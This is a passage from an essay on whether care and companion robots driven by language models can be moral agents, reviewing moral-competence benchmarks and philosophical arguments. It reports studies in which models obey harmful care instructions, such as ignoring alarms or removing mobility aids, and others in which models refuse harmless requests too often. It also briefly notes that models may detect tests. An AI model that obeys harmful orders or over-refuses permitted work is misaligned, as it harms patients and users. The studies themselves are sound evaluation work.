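Japanese did best on order alone. The models' answers often reflected Japanese people's weaker preferences for the many, the young or the high-status, but overshot and favoured the other side. Much of the Western advantage was also accidental, because in about two thirds of the well-calibrated English and Spanish results the model made the same choice almost every time, which happened to put the country in the right place. So the models did serve Chinese and Japanese users worse by this standard, but not because their answers missed the difference in preferences.

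Prompting helped unevenly. Telling the model which country it was in made no difference overall (τ was 0.051 either way). Adding an instruction to reason step by step made it less rigid, but τ fell to −0.079. The score rose to 0.319 only when the prompt included examples of how people in that country tend to choose. Ng and Kasneci had matched these examples to the survey, so some of the improvement may just come from the model following them. GPT-4o didn't improve even with the examples, and for choices between many and few, the models followed the survey's order less often than with the plain prompt.

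The audit has other weaknesses. It used only one story per setting for each kind of choice, always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first, and didn't involve a robot. Newer models have replaced all four that were tested, so the scores are weak evidence of how a companion sold now would behave.

A survey describes what a population prefers, but people preferring something doesn't make it right. For example, a rehabilitation robot could match the survey better by favouring chief executives more in countries where people care more about status, but homeless patients there would then wait longer. Ng and Kasneci accept this. They use the survey to detect differences, and say that rights and anti-discrimination law may require a robot to depart from local preferences.

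They found that in the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in 3% of runs on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 90%. This difference is worrying whatever the right answer is, because a patient's place in the queue could depend on which model the hospital's supplier had licensed.

### Three obstacles to measuring competence

It isn't obvious how to test a model's morals if neither a survey nor the model's own explanation can serve as the standard. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This definition of competence is narrower than the five abilities that Malle and Scheutz listed, but it makes clear what a test has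 to detect. The paper identifies three obstacles to evaluating moral competence.

They call the first the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Suppose a companion advises Margaret's son not to hide her tablet in jam. It would give the same answer whether it had taken account of her right to refuse or was only imitating advice columns about hidden medicine. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers need questions the models have never seen. The paper's own example is an artificial insemination case with unusually complicated family relationships. Even someone who thinks a good enough imitation could make a machine a moral agent would want to know whether the imitation holds up in unfamiliar cases.

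Another obstacle is that many considerations can affect a moral decision, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to your husband is usually wrong but is fine if you are planning his surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when told about the party, but ignore irrelevant details such as the day of the week. Existing models have sometimes failed much simpler tests. For example, they have given opposite answers to the same question when researchers switched from multiple choice to short written answers.

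The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a test with a single answer key may measure only agreement with whoever wrote it. Haas and colleagues suggest that culturally specific tests may be necessary. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

### Finding what matters

Lazar and his collaborators have tried to build tests that address some of these difficulties. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) review earlier work in *Beyond Verdicts* and object that most tests compare a model's verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, even though reasonable people disagree about ethics. They would prefer tests that assess the model's reasoning and use messy information instead of tidy cases.

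One tidy case concerns Mei, a nurse whose clinic could adopt digital records. The writer has already identified everything that matters, telling the reader that the change would save time, that some elderly patients would miss the personal touch, and that Mei faces a moral dilemma. In a real clinic, Mei would first have to notice that an old man had stopped asking questions since his nurse started looking at a screen.

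Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared responses to tidy and untidy cases. They asked six models and ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, say how important each was and why, reach a conclusion, and name any further information needed. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

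On 12 published cases, four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. The team then used 12 new cases that included irrelevant details and left out morally loaded words that could hint at the answer. On these, three models did significantly worse than the humans at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than other people.

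The reversal suggests that tidy cases make language models look better than they are. But the comparison used only 12 cases, and it favoured the humans because the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but took each model's first answer. The style of the answers may also have influenced the judges.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reached a much more favourable conclusion about newer models. The researchers generated 1,000 cases and prompted eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then repeated the prompt after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated chat or a short emotional story. A model that reliably identifies these features should give much the same list both times, so the researchers could look for failures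 without deciding which list was right.

They measured how similar the lists were in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Lists for two unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, because moral language is repetitive. When the lists were for the same case with and without distractions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. A very small, older model often scored no higher than expected for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

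Lazar concludes that, on this test, finding the relevant features of a written case "basically seems solved". That is probably too strong. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same vague list every time would get a perfect score. An average can also hide a serious omission. If a model listed ten features of Margaret's situation and a distraction made it omit only her allergy to the drug, its score would barely change.

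The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which had more pessimistic results. The two findings may be compatible, because Shaw and colleagues studied the models' moral judgments rather than their lists of features. A model could list the same considerations after a sad story and still weigh them differently.

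Lazar's group has also tested models for coherence across cases, which is harder to imitate than one good answer. They wrote sets of seven options that differed only in the amount of some good or bad thing, and had models choose between these and unrelated alternatives. A model that ranks helping five residents above helping two should choose helping five over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses helping two. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet received additional training. Models were less coherent on subjects further from that training. This matters for a companion because its users will eventually raise subjects its developers did not anticipate.

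### What the camera sees

A companion has to find the relevant features in a room without anyone describing them. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation by using short first-person videos of everyday activities. People annotated 190 clips with the visible facts, the reasons those facts give for acting, and several reasonable next actions. Twelve models then received about five seconds of each clip as a series of images and had to produce the same kinds of annotation.

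The researchers scored how well each model recovered the actions (A), the facts (F) and the links from facts through reasons to actions (S), and combined the three as

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3).

Multiplying the scores means that a model can't make up for missing the facts by guessing a plausible action. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 0.385 out of 1. The models were usually better at describing a scene than at identifying the range of reasonable actions. In one clip, a badminton player holds out the shuttlecock to someone nearby, but one model proposed the usual action of serving it over the net.

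The annotators couldn't list every sensible action, so these scores don't mean that the models behaved unreasonably most of the time. When three people tried 30 of the clips, their chosen actions also matched the annotations poorly (0.257). But a care robot could plausibly make the badminton mistake. If Margaret holds out her cup, she may want more tea or want someone to take the cup before she drops it.

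### Harmful orders

A model can also recognise what is wrong with an action and do it anyway. Azeem and colleagues tested several models on tasks a robot might have, such as choosing a facial expression for someone or deciding whom to trust. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". They also accepted dangerous requests, including requests to take away people's mobility aids. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and that the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation. The models are old, since the first version of the study dates from June 2024, although a journal published it in 2025. The researchers also examined only the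 models' written answers, not a robot's actions.

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models, some as recent as April 2026, in their simulated hospital room. They gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medicine, or refuse water to a patient because he speaks a foreign language. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

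On average, the models violated them 54.4% of the time. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for those anyone can download. Among the downloadable models, larger and newer ones did better, but extra training on medicine brought no clear overall benefit. Models refused openly destructive orders more often than plausible ones, such as orders to change a device's settings.

Some of these plausible orders would be fine from the right person. One was to increase the oxygen from a life support machine immediately, which a doctor might well say. The model had no way to check who was speaking, so perhaps it should have asked. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may make the models look worse than they are, but a robot that obeys even a fifth of such orders is still not fit for use on a hospital ward.

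The opposite fault is too much respect for rules. Lazar describes an experiment in which people asked models for harmless help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as ones that deserved refusal. xAI's Grok helped with nearly everything, including many harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini were somewhat better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If Margaret's care home banned residents from telephoning after six, whether her companion helped her reach her dying sister or recited the policy might depend on which model it ran on.

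Improving a model's written instructions seems to be a weak remedy. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the least safe models' prompts, violations fell only modestly. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* concludes that safety can't depend on the model's reasoning alone and needs external controls. Lazar replies that such controls need moral judgment too, since something still has to recognise which actions are wrong.

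A simple filter is enough for some dangers. It can limit the speed of an arm or keep the medicine drawer locked without understanding ethics. But several of the harmful orders in the hospital test were to do nothing, such as ignoring an alarm or leaving a thirsty man without water. A filter can't prevent these harms because there is no movement to block.

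## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

If a companion robot leaves a thirsty man without water because a visitor told it to, somebody has wronged him, perhaps the visitor, the care home or the manufacturer. The robot can have wronged him only if it is a moral agent. Most writers on the ethics of AI think that no machine is one. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, call this "an article of faith" in the field, though its members disagree about why it is true. The reasons matter because some would rule out any possible machine and others only the machines built so far.

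### Feeling

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows an imaginary creature from the philosophy of mind. A zombie in this sense is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but it has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and occasionally betray a friend, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Véliz thinks that robots and other automated systems are something like crude moral zombies, and that neither they nor real zombies could be moral agents:

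1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being must understand why it matters and be moved by it.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can do this.
4. Robots are not sentient.
5. So robots are not moral agents.

Suppose a care robot rolls onto Margaret's foot and backs away when she tells it that this hurts. According to Véliz, the robot has only followed an instruction. It has not responded to the reason Margaret gave, because it has no idea what hurting is. Véliz says that for a machine that feels nothing, values are "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their weight. MedEthEx scored harm, benefit and autonomy in much this way.

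Véliz doesn't require an agent to have felt the particular pain in question. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has had other pains. She also doesn't think sentience is sufficient. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent, and they feel pain, though perhaps less than most people. But they lack guilt and compassion, and she sides with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents. If she is right, Moor's two highest kinds of ethical machine are the same, because no machine could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without the consciousness that Moor reserved for full ethical agents.

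Most of the dispute is about whether acting for a reason requires sentience. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that four capacities necessary for moral agency don't depend on consciousness. A summary by the MINT Lab lists them as action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines future AI systems that identify what matters morally in a situation and act on it without having any experiences. Véliz would say such systems are impossible, so imagining them doesn't settle the question.

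Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, answer her better. They start from John Rawls's view that a person must have a sense of justice, which includes the capacity to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Acting from principles seems to require the right feelings, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls included this requirement. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair rules only while the rules suit them, as when a political party respects elections while it is weak and abolishes them once it has won one. Such a party is dangerous because its commitment will collapse when circumstances change, not because its members lack warm feelings about democracy. A machine's commitment could also survive changes of circumstance, and this does not obviously require feeling.

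They add that philosophers disagree about whether even a desire has to involve feeling. On one view, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be happening. On another, wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about. A robot could want things in the second sense. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system has a sense of justice, and they expect one would have it only if engineers deliberately designed it to.

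A reliable disposition does not by itself make a machine a moral agent. A lock on a medicine drawer reliably keeps thieves out, but it isn't honest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include software that intercepts a machine's unacceptable plans among the mechanisms that might supply its commitment. But a robot that would steal if its filter let it is more like a thief in handcuffs than an honest person. To act from a reason, the robot would have to change its behaviour when the reason changed. If Margaret had a sore shoulder, it would help her into her cardigan a different way until the shoulder healed. It would also take care with a neighbour's sore hip without having been told about hips. Such a robot would be keeping track of what makes rough handling wrong.

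Véliz could reply that the machine still wouldn't know what soreness is like, and that this would eventually show in its behavior. She predicts that machines will follow proxies for morality, such as not making people cry, and go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Current language models handle that example easily. They may fail on stranger ones. Experiments could test this, but they would face the problem of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it.

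Many moral reasons also have little to do with pain. If the robot read Margaret's letters while she slept and she never found out, it would have wronged her because the letters are private. Having felt pain doesn't seem to help anyone understand this. Here Véliz would have to rely on the other half of her premise, that an agent must be moved. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without some sentiment. But a robot's software does move it to act on what it has computed, and whether that could ever amount to caring is in dispute. Looking at people won't resolve this, because everyone who acts morally also feels things.

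The everyday connection between consciousness and blame doesn't resolve it either. If a carer treads on Margaret's glasses in the dark without noticing, people blame her less than if she had seen them. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, accept that awareness is relevant to responsibility in this way but deny that responsibility requires it. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the relevant kind of awareness is "access consciousness", in which information is available to a range of mental systems, so that an agent can deliberate and act on it. He thinks how anything feels is irrelevant, though Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against him. A robot could have something like access consciousness if its camera registered the glasses and its planning software took them into account.

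Véliz therefore gives a good reason to expect that an unfeeling moral agent would be very unlike a human one, but she doesn't show that such an agent is impossible.

### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow begins with moral decisions rather than machines. He draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and tells a story about a man named Adam.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued throughout his career for the greatest good of the greatest number, although he has often put his own family first. He left no instructions. Adam loves him and can't decide what to do, so he consults a phone app trained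 on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage, and with Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can console themselves that they acted sensibly. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about what he did to his father, whatever the app recommended. Sparrow's argument against moral machines builds on this difference:

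1. A moral decision belongs to the one who makes it, who must be capable of remorse if it was wrong.
2. Remorse makes sense only in a being with a life that guilt could blight, and with a face and body expressive enough for others to tell real remorse from pretence.
3. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
4. So machines cannot make moral decisions.

Sparrow thinks machines can't give moral advice with any authority for much the same reason. Suppose a widow who once had to make this decision about her husband tells Adam that there are worse things than letting go. Her life gives weight to a remark that would be banal if printed on a tea towel. A machine can't "stand behind" its words as she can, so at best it can advise Adam the way a book does.

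Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies by changing the story. This time Adam agonises over the decision until he is almost out of time. He wants to ask whoever knew his father best, but that is Adam himself. The one who knows Adam best is Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, and accepts that he will be responsible for the decision. Gogoshin expects few people would criticise Adam for this.

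That seems right, but mainly because the second Adam takes the decision seriously. The first Adam would have been just as shallow if he had phoned the panel of experts and obeyed them without thinking. So the fault in Sparrow's story is Adam's, and we learn little about the app from it. But Hal is not obviously a moral adviser. It predicts what Adam would choose, and if Adam were greedy for his inheritance, an accurate prediction would reflect that greed. Gogoshin admits that Hal needn't have its own values, and that a good adviser should also raise considerations Adam has overlooked.

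Gogoshin also defends taking advice from a tea towel, because someone could read the message, think it over and decide to apply it to her own relationships without knowing who wrote it. The same is true of any advice that a person can check by thinking about it. Sparrow's point holds better for advice that Adam can't check. If the widow tells him that he will be able to live with his decision, he has reason to believe her because she has lived with hers. A companion robot could say the same, but it would only be reporting what happens to other people.

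Gogoshin observes that people usually know what is right and fail to do it out of selfishness, impulse or inattention. Guilt helps them do better. A machine that reliably knew and did what was right might not need guilt, but remorse also matters to the victim. If a robot gave Margaret her neighbour's heart tablets by mistake, it could report the error, apologise to her and check names more carefully. But she would not know, as she would with a horrified nurse, that the one who hurt her felt bad about it.

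The requirement of an expressive face is less convincing. People accept remorse in a letter from someone they have never met. Sparrow could reply that they do so only because they know what kind of creature writes letters, but then what matters is the writer's life, not her face. He also allows that machines might in principle establish themselves as beings capable of remorse, through their bodies and their place in our daily lives, though he suspects it would then be unclear whether they were still machines. His argument is therefore mostly about machines as we know them, despite his paper's title.

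A companion that had lived with Margaret for ten years would have a history of sorts, and might remember her husband's funeral. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a sense of justice belongs to someone who exercises it over a whole life, so it is hard to attribute one to a language model that runs for only a few minutes. Suppose Margaret's companion promises on Monday not to tell her daughter about a fall, and overnight the manufacturer replaces the model but keeps its memory file. On Tuesday the robot can recite the promise, but it isn't clear that whatever made the promise still exists to keep it. A robot would need more continuity than this before anyone could call its decisions its own in Sparrow's sense.

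### Blame and punishment

Being a moral agent includes being open to blame, and many people find it absurd to blame a machine. The objection runs as follows:

1. Others can hold a moral agent responsible for what it does.
2. Holding a being responsible means treating it as a fitting target for blame and sometimes punishment.
3. A being is a fitting target only if it can mind what others think of it or do to it.
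4. Machines cannot mind anything.
5. So machines are not moral agents.

Véliz says locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, because only a being that values its freedom can lose anything by being locked up. Sparrow and Flenady ask what it could mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse, and how anyone would know whether an attempt to punish it had succeeded. Engineers can retrain a robot that has done harm, but this is closer to repairing it than to punishing it.

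People blame a company for poisoning a river, and courts fine it, even though it has no feelings of its own. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, rejects the parallel with machines. A company makes decisions through committees and policies, but its freedom depends on the free choices of its human members. A machine's designers, by contrast, determine the beliefs and desires on which it acts. Courtenage compares the machine to a person who has been secretly manipulated, whom people would excuse.

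This argument doesn't depend on feeling, so it would excuse even a robot that could suffer. But it may also excuse humans, who, as Gogoshin notes, get many of their values from outside too. A woman whose parents brought her up to be honest still deserves credit for her honesty. One difference is that developers can produce many versions of a machine and keep the one that best does what they want, which parents can't do with a child. Courtenage accepts that the difference is partly one of degree, and that a machine with a sufficiently abstract design might be free enough to be responsible. Language models are a hard case because their developers train them to have general traits, such as honesty, without dictating what they do on each occasion, but also test those traits and adjust them at will.

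In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) questions whether blame is as demanding as the objection implies. A friend might promise to help you move house but stay in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. If you resent it and he keeps his next promise, he may have understood why breaking promises is wrong, or he may just want to avoid your resentment. You can't tell which, and your blame changes his behaviour either way. Gogoshin concludes that blame mainly trains people to behave acceptably, and that the real standard for blaming someone is whether they can reliably follow the community's norms. A robot might meet that standard, and it would then be responsible even if there were never any point in blaming it.

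This lowers the standard too far. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, and this capacity is what makes someone responsible. A man who has bullied his family every day for thirty years would then be less responsible than your friend in the bar. Gogoshin, who is sceptical that anyone deserves blame in a deep sense, may accept this, but most people would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

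Gogoshin also concedes that robots would leave a "blame vacuum", because they can't feel guilty and nobody can really forgive them. People might then look for a scapegoat. The proposed remedy is to create institutions that answer for those who can't answer for themselves, including some humans. The proposal is sensible, but it returns responsibility to people.

### The testimony gap

When a machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, it may be unfair to blame any human and pointless to blame the machine. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady argue that it comes with a testimony gap, which concerns what machines say rather than do.

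They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something is a kind of action. A speaker commits herself to giving reasons for her claim if somebody challenges it, and to acting as if it were true. Brandom's examples show what happens when the commitment is missing. A two-year-old who strolls into a room and announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because he isn't about to grab his favourite toy and run. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" at red things may be right every time, but it works like a measuring instrument. From these ideas Sparrow and Flenady reason that:

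1. To testify to something is to take responsibility for the claim.
2. Machines cannot take responsibility for anything.
3. So machines cannot testify, and what they say gives people no reason to believe it until some person vouches for it.

Suppose the care robot tells the night nurse that Margaret took her antibiotic at six, when she actually dropped it behind the bed. If the nurse relies on this and Margaret gets worse, "the robot said so" may excuse the nurse, but it doesn't justify her belief. For that, somebody must have been entitled to vouch for the robot's reports, such as an engineer who tested its camera or a manager who compared its records with the nurses' own for several months. Sparrow and Flenady don't insist that this person understand how the software works. A good record may be enough if someone with sound judgement has observed it. But they think people can always discover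 later that they were wrong to trust a machine, so this justification is never final. The home might also unjustly hold the nurse responsible for reports she had no means of checking.

Sparrow and Flenady would agree that people believe thermometers without asking them to take responsibility, because a manufacturer has already vouched for them. A companion robot presents a bigger problem because it reports on many more things. It may tell Margaret's daughter that her mother seemed lonely this week, or that the new carer was short with her. The manufacturer can't have tested the robot's judgments of new carers as it would test a thermometer's readings, but the daughter hears an ordinary sentence and may trust it as she would trust a person's.

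Robots may also come closer to making assertions than Sparrow and Flenady allow. They remark that ChatGPT can sometimes state that red things are coloured but can't stop when a traffic light turns red, which a robot can do. If the care robot says that the floor is wet, steers round the puddle and fetches a warning sign, it acts on what it says, unlike the two-year-old. It still can't answer for the claim if it is false, so it meets only half of Brandom's requirement. The testimony gap is no additional evidence that machines aren't moral agents, because Sparrow and Flenady assume that machines can't be responsible and work out what follows for the people who listen to them.

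### Holding machines responsible in part

Daniel Tigard thinks that people needn't choose between treating a robot as fully responsible and treating it as a thermometer. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he builds on P. F. Strawson, who located responsibility in the ways people respond to each other, such as with resentment and gratitude. According to Gogoshin, Tigard also adopts the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility, each of which tracks something different about an agent. Applied to Margaret's companion, they might look like this:

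- *Attributability* concerns an agent's character. After a few weeks, Margaret might reasonably call the robot pushy.
- *Answerability* concerns its judgements. She might ask the robot why it told the nurse about her tablet, and tell it that this wasn't a good enough reason.
- *Accountability* concerns its regard for others. She might resent the robot for not caring that she had asked it to keep quiet.

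The first two responses make some sense even if the robot feels nothing. It can have stable tendencies, and it can offer reasons and change its behaviour when she rejects them, although those reasons may not have produced its decision. The third response is misplaced if the robot has no regard for anybody. On Tigard's approach, a machine could be responsible in one of these ways but not the others.

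Tigard notes that people fine companies without expecting them to feel what a guilty person would. Sanctions might similarly improve a machine that learns from its treatment, though he thinks they are less likely to work on a machine more intelligent than humans. He clarified in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, published the same year, that AI systems are too unlike us to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He places responsibility primarily with the human community, which now includes some artificial agents.

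This doesn't make machines moral agents in the full sense, but it does show that the argument from blame and punishment takes too narrow a view of holding someone responsible, which also includes asking for their reasons and correcting them. Véliz would object that the more people direct their complaints at machines, the more easily the designers and owners will escape responsibility. If Margaret tells her companion off, it may stop nagging her, while the manufacturer never hears about it and goes on selling pushy robots. That danger is serious and a reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could be one.

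### Whether appearance is enough

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, proposed in 2009 to stop looking for agency inside the machine. Gogoshin's summary of his view suggests this argument:

1. People cannot observe each other's minds, so they treat others as responsible agents because of how those others appear and behave.
2. They are right to do this.
3. Robots could appear and behave in the same ways.
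4. People would then be right to treat robots as responsible agents too.

Coeckelbergh calls this kind of agency and responsibility "virtual", because people ascribe it independently of what is really there. John Danaher similarly argues that if a robot seems to suffer in the way that beings with moral status do, we should grant it that status too. Damiano and Dumouchel's relational theory of emotion, which equates sincerity with consistency, supports a similar view.

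An outward sign is good evidence of an inner state only if the sign would probably be absent without that state. When a colleague blushes at the mention of her mistake, others conclude that she is embarrassed, because few people can blush at will. Suppose a company gives its robot cheeks that glow pink whenever someone mentions a mistake, because customers liked this in tests. The cheeks will glow whether or not the robot is embarrassed, so the glow is not evidence of embarrassment. A language model's apologies have much the same problem, because the model learned them from human apologies.

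People also don't judge each other by appearance alone. If a neighbour lets himself into your kitchen at night and smashes your plates, seeming to know what he is doing, you will be furious. But you will stop blaming him if you learn that he was sleepwalking, even though his behaviour looked deliberate. You were using his appearance as evidence of something else. Coeckelbergh is right about how people usually judge whether someone is responsible, but it doesn't follow that responsibility consists in looking responsible.

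Sparrow, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, would reject the first premise. In his view, we ordinarily see a friend's grief in her face rather than infer it, and we don't wonder whether she has a mind. We do wonder this about a machine, and we can't answer the question from any amount of further output. Sparrow therefore gives outward expression as much importance as Coeckelbergh does, but draws the opposite conclusion.

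Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that researchers can put an AI system through the same choice under many different conditions, whereas nobody can run controlled experiments on how firmly a human is committed to justice. In this respect, a robot is easier to judge than a person. Researchers could check, for example, whether a companion keeps Margaret's secret when her daughter begs to know it or when the manufacturer would profit from its disclosure. They can also intervene on a model's internal states to see which considerations affect its conclusion. These methods have limits, because a model may detect that it is being tested, and the science of reading its internal states is still young.

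The parallel with humans therefore fails, because a robot's appearance is weaker evidence than a person's, and because people judging whether a robot deserves their trust have other evidence that they could never get about each other.

### What synthetic ethics needs from the robot

Because synthetic ethics places ethics in the interaction between people and robots, it might work even if every objection to machine agency succeeded. We can test this by asking who has to be a moral agent at each step of a project. At Ølby, the Danish care centre, people decided that the robot should serve coffee instead of water, and the robot only has to bring it. A child could learn to lose gracefully by playing chess against iCat, even though iCat doesn't understand what that means. In both cases the robot has to affect people in ways that researchers can study, but people make the moral judgements.

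Véliz could therefore accept most of synthetic ethics. It even fits her view, because a team that revises a robot after watching how it affects people is taking responsibility for it. The method also prepares researchers to vouch for a robot, since someone who has observed it for months can better testify to its reliability than a salesman who has only read about it.

But Damiano and Dumouchel want social robots to have some authority, like the child-minder that Baron imagined telling George to stop. Authority doesn't always require moral agency. A traffic light has the authority to stop drivers because a city council backs it, and a child-minder could enforce a rule about the stove on the authority of George's parents. But if George snatches a toy from his sister, the robot has to work out whether he is bullying her or taking back his own property. Whatever it decides, he may protest that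 it isn't fair. The robot is then making a moral claim on him. His parents were at work, so they can vouch for the robot's general record but not for this decision.

The robot needs enough moral competence to make a reasonable decision, and George needs a person he can appeal to, who can overrule the robot and make amends to him. The second requirement is easy to neglect because people may obey a robot that nobody has vouched for, as many did when a robot urged them to continue a menial task. Researchers who only observed a robot child-minder in a home might see an obedient boy and conclude that nothing was wrong, so they would need to decide who is responsible for the robot's orders before switching it on.

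A robot that questions rules also needs competence, but how much else it needs depends on whether a person makes the final decision. A care robot that asks the nurse whether Margaret's dose can wait until Margaret has finished a call to her dying sister must recognise that the call matters more than punctuality. It doesn't have to care about the sister, because the nurse will decide. If the nurse doesn't reply and the robot waits anyway, it has acted on its own judgement, and somebody must answer for that judgement. This is harder than vouching for the robot's reports, because a person can check past reports against the facts but can't list in advance all the rules that the robot might find reason to question.

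Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's idea of a robust disposition would be a useful addition to the method. Damiano and Dumouchel's cycle focuses on how people respond to a robot. For a robot with some discretion, researchers should also vary the pressure people put on it. The Nao that refused to walk off a table agreed to once somebody promised to catch it. A care robot might likewise postpone Margaret's dose for the sake of her sister, but also for a visitor who found the interruption annoying. Researchers would want to know whether the robot was responding to the purpose of the rule or to the last person who spoke.

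Some parts of a partnership require more than a competent robot and a person who is responsible for it. If the companion tells Margaret's daughter about Margaret's fall after promising not to, it may apologise. A team using synthetic ethics could observe how residents react to such apologies and write a guideline, for instance that a robot may apologise only if someone has recorded the error and will try to correct it. That would make the apology more honest. Margaret might then say that she forgives the robot, and be friendlier to it. But if the robot is not a moral agent, there is nothing in it to forgive, and the researchers couldn't find out whether it is one by watching her.

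## Whether companions should be given moral decisions

Engineers can build a care robot that weighs Margaret's health against her right to refuse a tablet. Care homes and families still have to decide whether to let it act on the result, and they can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether a machine could be a moral agent.

### Do robots need to reason about ethics?

Machine ethicists have given several reasons for building machines that make moral judgments. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected all of them in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral matters without a person's input at the time and aims at more than safety. A robot could meet this definition even if it made no sense to blame it for anything. Formosa and Ryan replied to each objection in *Making Moral Machines*. Sison and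 Redín (2021) then used Aristotle's ethics to assess both sides in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*.

Some machine ethicists say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, nurseries and armies, where their actions can lead to deaths. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. People expect a therapy dog in a care home to behave reliably, but not to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do.

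Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need to reason about ethics just because it can burn someone. But they think some machines must, such as a self-driving car that will hit one of two people when there is no time for a human to decide. Sison and Redín reply that people created this situation by putting the car on the road, and could still restrict or ban it, just as a government that owns landmines can choose not to lay them. Their reply applies even better to companions, since few decisions in a living room have to be made within half a second.

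### Safe robots and moral robots

Preventing harm is a more serious reason for giving companions moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by making them safer or by limiting where people use them. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Calling a robot "moral" when it is only safe also encourages people to believe it cares about them, which may help the manufacturer sell it.

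Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an artificial moral agent. In a joint reply, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) also applied the term to machines designed to avoid unethical consequences. A lift door with a sensor might qualify under this definition, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not object to such doors.

Formosa and Ryan describe three cases in which safety isn't enough. A robot that merely avoids doing harm won't pull you out of a river. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to choose between patients. And a robot built only for safety would press Margaret to take every tablet, whatever she wanted. Formosa and Ryan would let a robot make such judgments when handing them to a person is impossible, too slow, "too inefficient" or otherwise inappropriate.

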